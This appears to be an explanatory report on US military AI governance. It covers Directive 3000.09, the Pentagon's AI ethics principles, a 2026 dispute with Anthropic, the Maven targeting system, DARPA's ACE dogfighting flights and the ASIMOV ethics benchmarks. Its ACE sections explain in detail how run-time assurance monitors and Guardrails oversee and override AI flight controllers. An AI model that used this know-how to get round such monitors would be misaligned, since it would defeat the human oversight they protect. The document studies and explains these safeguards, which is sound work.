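The Pentagon's policy staff wrote both versions. Ash Carter signed the first as deputy secretary of defense, and Kathleen Hicks signed the second. The Pentagon revised the directive because of a ten-year administrative deadline, not a research result. Horowitz had come from the University of Pennsylvania, where he studied military technology, and had written with Scharre for a think tank about human control of weapons. Academic expertise therefore reached the rule through people such as Horowitz, not through DARPA.

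The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, published a study of military autonomy in July 2012, four months before the directive. The study came early enough that it could have influenced the directive, but it was mainly about how the forces could make better use of autonomy, while the directive's central provisions are about preventing unintended attacks.

DARPA is not on the working group that supports the senior reviews, though its parent office is. DARPA must follow the directive like the rest of the department, but the review seldom affects its work. It usually hands a project over before formal development, which begins after engineers have reduced the main technical risks. The directive also excludes tests and experiments from its definition of "fielding". DARPA can therefore normally build and test an experimental autonomous weapon before it needs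 senior approval under this process.

### Five ethical principles

Most of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI came from a different group of advisers. The Defense Innovation Board brings in outsiders from technology companies and universities, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it at the time. In October 2019, after a consultation of more than a year, the board recommended five principles. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them on 21 February 2020:

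- Responsible: people use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology and how it was developed, with methods, data sources and documentation they can audit.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
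- Governable: the department designs AI to do its intended job, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave.

The board's influence is clear because the Pentagon kept all five headings and much of the wording. However, the Pentagon changed the board's call to "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize". The board's text on governability also mentioned both human and automated ways of disengaging a system, while the adopted text does not specify who or what should do it.

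The principles apply to all of the department's AI, including software that is not part of a weapon. They had little force on their own because they came with no approval process. The 2023 directive gave them more force by requiring officials to check for consistency with them in senior reviews.

### Did Explainable AI lead to the traceability principle?

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded about a dozen teams to look for ways to show users why a model had given an answer. For example, an image classifier might highlight the part of a photograph that led it to identify a tank. If the highlighted part is a muddy road, the analyst has a reason to distrust the answer.

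David Gunning, the programme's first manager, and three colleagues reported in 2021 that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of studying them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong.

XAI was two years old when the board made its recommendations, and the board very likely knew about it. But the word "explainable" does not appear in the traceability principle, which has a different goal. It requires records of how people built a system and which data they used. A model that explained every answer would still need these records, and a neural network with excellent records could satisfy much of the principle even if nobody could explain its individual answers.

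The 2023 directive asks for technology that is "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre attributes this addition to the ethical principles and to the spread of deep learning since 2012, which made systems harder to understand. He does not mention DARPA. DARPA's XAI programme helped to popularise the term "explainable AI", so it may have influenced the vocabulary that officials used in 2023. That would be a much weaker effect than giving the Pentagon the principle or a test for meeting it.

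### The January 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first. According to Liang (2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), he told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints. The strategy also dismissed "utopian idealism" in the department's approach to responsible AI, but it did not remove the five principles from Directive 3000.09.

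The new policy led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept contract changes that removed these limits, and the company refused.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that AI could allow surveillance of Americans on a scale that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for illegal surveillance and that its rules already covered autonomous weapons. It also objected in principle to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. A commander cannot easily plan operations that depend on software if its maker may object during a mission.

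The disagreement was partly about how much protection Directive 3000.09 provides. The directive allows fully autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than US policy sets. The Pentagon can also change the directive on its own, whereas it would need a supplier's agreement to change a contract. But the public can vote out a government that loosens its rules on weapons, and has no such control over a company.

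On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Liang describes these steps as unprecedented coercion of a major US technology company. The Pentagon had up to six months to phase Claude out.

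OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The contract language it published cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023. The testing requirements in that version might therefore still apply between the two parties if the Pentagon later weakened the rule, depending on the rest of the contract.

Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another law. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted legally.

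In June the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy. Trump's memorandum on AI in national security bars companies from disabling models the government has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Whatever happens in Anthropic's case, other suppliers now have good reason to expect that they would lose government work if they set similar limits.

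### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that grew out of the Pentagon's 2017 project to analyse drone footage. Maven combines information from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That average of one every 86 seconds shows how many targets there were to check. It doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each one, because many teams work at once and can prepare targets in advance.

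One strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

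Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike, The Next Web reported that month. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

The deaths and the military's use of Maven in the campaign are well established, but it remains unclear whether Maven recommended the school, ranked it or merely displayed a target that people had already chosen. The explanations in the press imply different failures. If a database still listed the building as military, software could have processed the record correctly and recommended the wrong target. A human analyst using the same record might have made the same mistake. If people relied too heavily on AI, they had a chance to notice the error but trusted the system instead of checking.

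Directive 3000.09 would probably not have prevented any of these failures. A missile sent to a location people have approved does not select its own target, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, including separate software that recommends targets. If engineers built the same function into a weapon, the directive would treat it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because suggesting and ranking targets are among the functions it lists. The weapon would then have to meet the directive's testing requirements but would still not need a senior review.

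The ethical principles do apply to Maven, and one of them, traceability, calls for data sources that staff can audit. But the directive does not require a senior official to confirm that such software meets the principles. The law of war also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use.

Some analysts want to change the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software connecting sensors, target selection and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would cover the stage at which a mistake like the one in Minab can begin. But it is hard to decide which software to include, since maps, intelligence databases and translation tools all contribute to targeting. Just Security favours a more limited update. A rule could also focus on human checks, for example by requiring staff to confirm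 the age of the intelligence behind every recommended target. This would work whether a person or a machine had suggested the target.

### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. Public reporting up to early December shows no revised text, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

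The administration still calls for some safeguards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that AI in use should be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear accountability. But according to Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026), the memorandum also orders "a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

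Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the Pentagon would analyse the risks in so short a time. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on US or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host US bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego added that an enemy therefore has a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon fielded too quickly. Research on deception is thus relevant to alliances as well as to the safety of individual weapons.

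A series of annual defence acts requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes or waives the directive. The department must report any change to the defence committees within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It must also report each year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The act for fiscal year 2026 added the requirement to report waivers, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Because these reports go to Congress, the committees may know about a change or waiver that the public does not.

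In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the review process into law in its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The bill explains human judgement in more detail than the directive does. Weapons would need a way for people to supervise and stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The House committee's version would only require the Pentagon to update its own rule, leaving it more discretion. Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

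The Senate bill would give an important role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office points testers to GARD's tools. But the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, and a strict testing requirement will achieve little if there are too few people to carry out the tests.

### New posts and the Autonomous Warfare Command

While the directive was under revision, the Pentagon created new organisations to get autonomous weapons to the forces faster. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was already working under Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, and Gallego (2026) asked in his letter whether it had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had since created the post of portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, whose holder reports directly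 to senior leadership.

In the 2026 defence act, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare for more advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Its chairs are the deputy secretary, who can waive the directive's senior review, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who takes part in both stages of that review.

On 30 September Hegseth announced the largest change, a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to overcome an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology, according to Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces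 new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial level of operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Owen West, who leads the planning, is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the forces. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if lawmakers do not act. The Senate committee's June bill also called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the idea has some support in Congress.

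The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective" unmanned forces rapidly with industry. It is also meant to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying its own weapons. The 2023 directive makes the heads of the military departments, US Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. Other combatant commanders only have to use weapons in the way officials approved. If the new command starts to develop weapons, the Pentagon will need to make its head responsible for submitting them, or make clear that another organisation must do so.

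## Air Combat Evolution: demonstrating AI in a fighter aircraft

In September 2023 an AI agent flew a fighter jet in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit but did not need to take over. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA launched in 2019 to develop AI for air combat and to find out how far pilots would trust it.

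### Why DARPA chose dogfighting

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft within sight of each other. DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future wars, but new fighter pilots still learn dogfighting early because it tests skill and builds trust. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) applied the same reasoning to AI, which would have to master the basics before pilots relied on it for anything harder. The agency wanted AI to do the split-second manoeuvring while the pilot directed a group of uncrewed aircraft, which a pilot cannot do while constantly checking on the AI.

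Dogfights are also easy to study because they have a clear objective and a measurable result, and physics limits what the aircraft can do. But they leave out one of the hardest decisions in war, because each side already knows which aircraft is the enemy.

### The AlphaDogfight simulation

DARPA began with AlphaDogfight, a contest in simulation. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and the practice opponents, and eight teams developed AI agents to fly a simulated F-16. In the final, in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against a human pilot, call sign "Banger", who had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

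The laboratory's own account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* by DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), attributes the result to very accurate shooting, often head-on as the aircraft first met. The simulation also helped the AI by always giving it the exact position, speed and direction of both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) noted never happens in real combat. The AI had a further advantage because, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, nobody had trained it to follow the safety rules that pilots observe in practice fights.

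The simulated gun also fired no bullets. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of its opponent, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second at a distance of d feet as

(3000 − d) / 2500

In the simulator, damage built up twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750 feet, which favoured an agent that could hold its aim while rushing towards another aircraft. A real pilot has to worry about a collision. The AI's advantage inside the simulator was probably not luck, since Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up, also beat a weapons course graduate 5–0. ACE's manager, Dan Javorsek, called the simulator a "limited environment" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), and said the goal had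 been to earn fighter pilots' respect.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had planned to test the agents on small drones next, but saved a year or more by going straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to imitate other aircraft. Agents from four organisations flew it against simulated opponents in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems, but said that live flight differed from the simulations in some ways.

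The X-62A made 21 test flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the last tests, the AI flew against a real F-16, first defensively, then offensively, and finally nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), a distance they would cover in just over a second if that was their closing speed.

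Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. DARPA and the Air Force did not disclose who won. The flights are therefore much better evidence that the AI could fly safely near another aircraft than that it could beat a human in a real aircraft.

### How a learned controller becomes safe enough to fly

The AI pilots learned largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Safety rules can be part of that reward. In AlphaDogfight, an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the fight, so Lockheed Martin's developers penalised their agent for flying low. The penalty at each step was about 0.03 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200 feet. The agent learned to pull up before it reached the limit.

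Even with a penalty, the agent may fly too low if the expected reward for a shot is large enough, or in a situation its training did not cover. Developers therefore have to check what it has learned. Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, describes its procedure in *Autonomy for the World*. Its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day and had to win more than 90% of those in which they started with the advantage. Engineers then tested the software on aircraft hardware before a supervised flight. The flight rules included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet.

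On early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively when trying to shoot. Engineers added a limit on its approach, based on the distance to the target, and retrained it. Each such change requires new tests, including tests of manoeuvres that worked before, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Moving an unchanged agent to another computer can also affect its performance. Pope and colleagues found that different graphics processors rounded numbers differently, by about one part in a million, and that this was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. They fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places.

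The last protection is a separate monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual design, in which a simple program monitors a complicated one and switches to a backup controller when the aircraft is about to break a limit. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. The Air Current reports that the X-62A's version dates from the late 1990s and checks more than 200 limits. If the aircraft gets too close to one, the system disconnects the AI, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but the monitor allowed the school to rate every ACE test as low risk.

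### A monitor for minimum altitude

Suppose the floor is 10,000 feet. A monitor that waits until the aircraft reaches 10,000 feet will act too late, because a diving aircraft keeps losing height while it pulls up. The monitor has to predict how much height the recovery will use:

height lost = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the rate of descent, t is the delay before the aircraft responds and a is the upward acceleration during the recovery. Let t be 1 second and a be 100 feet per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft descending at 250 feet per second will lose about 560 feet, so the monitor must take over by 10,560 feet. At twice that rate it will lose 1,750 feet, more than three times as much, so the monitor must take over by 11,750 feet. A real monitor would add a margin for wind and sensor errors.

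A sudden switch can be unpleasant for a pilot and may interrupt a manoeuvre that was still safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βm)

The margin m is how far inside its limits the aircraft would stay if the backup took over now. In the altitude example, m is the lowest predicted height minus the floor. The constant β sets how early the system starts to intervene. With β at 0.005 per foot, the backup supplies less than 1% of the command at a margin of 1,000 feet, 37% at 200 feet and all of it at zero.

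In one test, a pilot deliberately tried to fly through a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. It completed all 14 test points, although the forces on the aircraft briefly exceeded their limits by fractions of a g because the controls took time to respond. The mathematical guarantee is only as accurate as the model of the aircraft, which left out wind. A human flew the aircraft in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes earlier tests of a related monitor with a neural network in control, but only in simulation.

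### What 21 flights can prove

Javorsek moved from DARPA to the Air Force's operational testers, where he directed US testing of the F-35. In a 2022 briefing to the civil aviation regulator, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, he suggested measuring autonomous aircraft by flight hours per "disengagement" (each time a human has to take over). Car companies use a similar measure. But he pointed out that showing a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver would take 275 million miles of driving, and that the Air Force had only one or two suitable test aircraft.

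Even if all 21 X-62A flights had passed without an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at the 95% confidence level. This calculation is valid only if the same system flew every time, but engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

Javorsek proposed a different standard for systems that nobody can fully predict. If engineers can limit what the system is physically able to do, they can test it and base the risk assessment on those limits. Otherwise they should redesign the system or the test. The evidence for safety then comes mostly from the monitor and much less from understanding the AI.

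### Measuring pilots' trust

ACE set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust, according to DARPA's *ACE* programme page. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. A pilot who trusts the AI too little wastes attention supervising it, and one who trusts it too much will miss its mistakes.

What pilots say about trusting the AI may not match their behaviour. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 17 military aviators in a simulator and found that what they said about trust was not enough to predict how much they used automation. ACE therefore also watched what pilots did. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets with sensors that recorded their physical responses. They managed a wider battle on a screen while the aircraft manoeuvred, and eye tracking showed how they divided their attention between this task and the flying. A pilot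 who often looks up from the screen may not trust the AI, or may just find the task dull or the manoeuvre uncomfortable.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports an experiment, partly funded by ACE, on an aid that helps pilots to divide their attention. Pilots using the aid performed better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. The aircraft was real, but the AI's control of it was simulated. The result shows that a display can change how pilots work with an autonomous system, and gives little evidence about whether ACE's agents deserved their trust. An aid that raised trust in an unreliable agent would make flying more dangerous. According to slides from a 2022 presentation hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association, a system that adjusts trust during flight must continuously measure the machine's trustworthiness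 as well as the human's trust.

### Beyond visual range

By September 2026 AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), deals with fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. There the AI must act on incomplete and possibly misleading sensor data instead of the perfect information it had in AlphaDogfight.

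AIR will use ordinary F-16s that the Air Force and DARPA have converted under a project called VENOM. Companies working on ACE designed the conversion kit, which lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown one of these aircraft. The programme's departing manager, James Valpiani, who had run the Test Pilot School during the X-62A dogfights, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it.

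The X-62A has also begun to use real sensors. AI agents used an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts in eight test flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. Finding a known aircraft on a test range is still much easier than telling enemies from friends and airliners in a crowded sky.

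The main intended user is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which plans to buy large numbers of uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters. One prototype, the YFQ-44A, has flown alongside F-35s (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). Another, the YFQ-42A, has fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The X-62A's monitor can hand a problem to a safety pilot after a few seconds. Collaborative combat aircraft have no safety pilot on board, so one that loses contact with its operator needs a backup that can bring it home or end the flight safely.

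### What the demonstrations changed

ACE's clearest effect was on testing, where it showed that engineers could change a learned controller overnight and fly it the next day if an independent system protected the aircraft. The Aviationist (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin has since used the X-62A to test AI that evades missiles, and could check software updates within hours. The Air Force received more than 30 proposals for the three experiments it planned to choose for the X-62A in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

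Certification has changed much less. Valpiani said in TWZ's April 2024 article *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for systems that an aircraft needs to fly safely. ACE avoided this obstacle by putting an uncertified agent in a protected test aircraft. Its methods could help regulators write a standard, but testing an agent safely does not amount to approving it for regular use.

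ACE plausibly influenced procurement, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, named it among several projects that contributed to the uncrewed jets. The Air Force also wanted those jets because they would be cheaper than crewed fighters, and it could have pursued them without a dogfight demonstration.

The demonstrations probably did most to change what people expected of AI. The AlphaDogfight final had more than 440,000 views on YouTube by 2022. Three weeks after the final, Defense Secretary Mark Esper announced that AI would fly real aircraft in dogfights by 2024, although DARPA had already planned live flights in 2019. In May 2024 Kendall rode in the X-62A while AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). He said afterwards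 that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight could not have tested that decision, because the AI had only one opponent and no real weapons.

No rule on autonomous weapons is known to have changed because of ACE. The dogfights took place eight months after the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, so they could not have caused the revision.

### Obeying rules and choosing targets

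In DARPA's 2024 video on the X-62A flights, a speaker quoted by TWZ said that the AI had broken none of the training rules, which "codify the airman safety and ethical norms". The flights showed that a learned controller could follow rules while trying to win, even at high speed near another aircraft. This is a real achievement, since early critics could reasonably doubt that such a controller would respect any rule in those conditions.

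But these rules concerned altitude, distance and similar quantities that an aircraft can measure. A monitor can enforce a floor of 10,000 feet by comparing the aircraft's altitude with that limit. Some legal limits also translate into measurements, such as a ban on firing outside a set area or without an operator's permission, and a monitor could enforce those well. Whether an aircraft is a lawful target, however, has to be judged from uncertain evidence about what it is and what it is doing. In 1988 the crew of a US cruiser, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. A monitor that relied on the same mistaken identification would have allowed the shot.

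The tests avoided the problem of target selection by design. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), a safety study for flying a neural network with a monitor, required good weather, preplanned scenarios and no hostile interference. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet face uncooperative opponents or use real-world sensors. The infrared tests of 2026 have started to address the lack of real-world sensors. To test target selection, DARPA would have to include civilian aircraft, decoys and ambiguous contacts in its scenarios, and count the times when the AI should have held its fire. It could do this in AIR's work beyond visual range. A separate DARPA programme, ASIMOV, studies how to measure ethical behaviour in autonomous weapons.

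## ASIMOV: trying to measure whether an autonomous weapon can act ethically

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is trying to find a way to measure how ethically an autonomous weapon behaves. It opened to bidders in January 2024. The programme pays for tests and does not build weapons or the software that controls them. Its name refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who set out three laws for robots in 1942 and wrote many stories about how they go wrong. Programme manager T. J. Klausutis said "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" when DARPA (2024) announced the contracts.

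### Measuring the situation and the system

DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asks for two measures: the ethical difficulty of a situation, meaning how hard it would be for any system to act properly in it, and the readiness of a system, meaning how difficult a situation it can handle. Testers need both because a drone that harms no civilians in an empty desert gives little evidence of how it would act in a harder situation.

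DARPA suggested expressing readiness in levels, like the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to grade an invention's maturity. A weapon would get a separate level for each of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, perhaps level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".

The programme's standard of good conduct is "military operational values". DARPA defines these as the "principles, standards, or qualities" that people consider important and that guide the decisions and actions of military personnel during operations. That definition alone could cover both loyalty to one's own unit and mercy to prisoners. DARPA narrows it by tying the benchmark to military doctrine, the law of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards that people can list. It also makes the commander's intent central, so a weapon that avoided all risk by ignoring its orders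 would not score well.

The five principles are an awkward basis for testing a machine, because several describe what people do. In DARPA's own examples, "equitable" means that developers took deliberate steps to reduce bias, and "traceable" means that they used methods and data others can audit. A simulated battle can't show whether they did either. DARPA's example for "reliable", the ability to shut down a misbehaving system, comes from the Pentagon's definition of "governable". If the agency itself can put a behaviour under the wrong principle, separate grades for the five may be less distinct than they look.

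### Scenarios from a simulator

Each team has to build a simulator that can generate large numbers of scenarios, because nobody could stage thousands of them with real people. The simulator also has to produce the images that a weapon's cameras, laser sensors and radar would capture. Testers can make a situation harder step by step by adding forces, weakening communications, changing the rules of engagement or letting the enemy use deception. The second phase adds perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack, and orders that create dilemmas near civilians.

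DARPA also wants "test ports", which let testers read the intermediate steps of a system's reasoning. Suppose a drone holds its fire when a child is standing beside a tank. It may have recognised the child, or it may have failed to see the tank. The outcome is the same, but only the first explanation is reassuring. If the Pentagon adopted such a test, it would have to make suppliers open up their software, which many treat as a trade secret.

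### What counts as success for a benchmark

The programme has two phases of 12 months, the second of them optional. DARPA scores the benchmarks on three measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of test situations that the benchmark can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials that get the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far a team can cut the number of inputs and keep 90% of the first phase's coverage | – | Not yet set |

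A benchmark that used 100 inputs but still worked with 40 would have a compactness of 2.5. Testers care about compactness because every input takes time and money to collect.

Meeting the targets would show little about whether the scores are morally right. Repeatability is supposed to depend on the "correct level", but there is no answer key for ethics. In DARPA's worked example, repeatability is 60% because 30 of 50 similar trials return the same score. Calculated that way, a benchmark that gave every weapon the same score would be 100% repeatable.

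DARPA leaves much of the moral checking to a group of advisers on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). They help define the test conditions, judge the simulated scenes from a human point of view, advise on how to break down military values, and review how systems performed in each round. The call gives them no power to reject a benchmark. A separate government group, which includes military testers, checks the teams' results and can supply its own scenarios.

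### Seven teams and three ways to find the hard cases

DARPA chose CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. CoVar's contract is worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The most public information is available about CoVar, Kitware and Saab, whose approaches make the ethical judgement at different points in the test.

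CoVar (2024) says that its system, GEARS, will create a "new mathematics of ethics" from knowledge graphs, which describe a scene as a network of things and the relations between them. A graph might record that a truck is parked beside a clinic and that the commander wants the road kept open. GEARS then calculates an "ethical challenge rating" from the graph. People can read the graph and argue about it, but a relation that nobody included cannot affect the rating.

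Kitware's team builds the judgement into a long list of checks. Its benchmark, REBAR, divides the five principles into 43 attributes, then into 121 kinds of behaviour, and finally into 135 things that a computer can observe in a simulation.

Saab, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asks people or their stand-ins to compare outcomes. Saab describes a language model that alters scenarios to raise the ethical stress gradually. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one leader from Saab and one from MIT, tested a related DARPA-funded method on civilian problems. The method first records measurable results, such as the damage from a fire. A judge then picks the preferable of two sets of results, and the method builds a score from many such choices. Because each simulation costs money, the method uses earlier results to choose the next scenario.

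SEED-SET found up to twice as many suitable test cases as competing methods. In a power-grid example, it chose very different cases for a stakeholder who cared about neglected areas and one who cared about cost. Parashar and colleagues do not say which stakeholder is right. GPT-4o, a language model, usually judged the cases, using instructions that stated what to prefer. The results therefore show that the method can follow a stated preference, but they are little evidence of what real stakeholders would choose. In a test of a weapon, whoever wrote those instructions would be setting the values.

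CoVar and Kitware both use Falcon, a simulator made by Duality AI (2025). This should make their results easier to compare, but any unrealistic feature of Falcon could mislead both teams in the same way.

### Kitware's drone finds its target and overlooks bystanders

The most complete published result is from Kitware's team. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) programmed a simulated quadcopter to search an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and report it. They ran it in 215 set-ups, varying its direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were.

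The drone was good at recognising military and civilian objects and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets when bystanders were close, even in set-ups with a low difficulty rating. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

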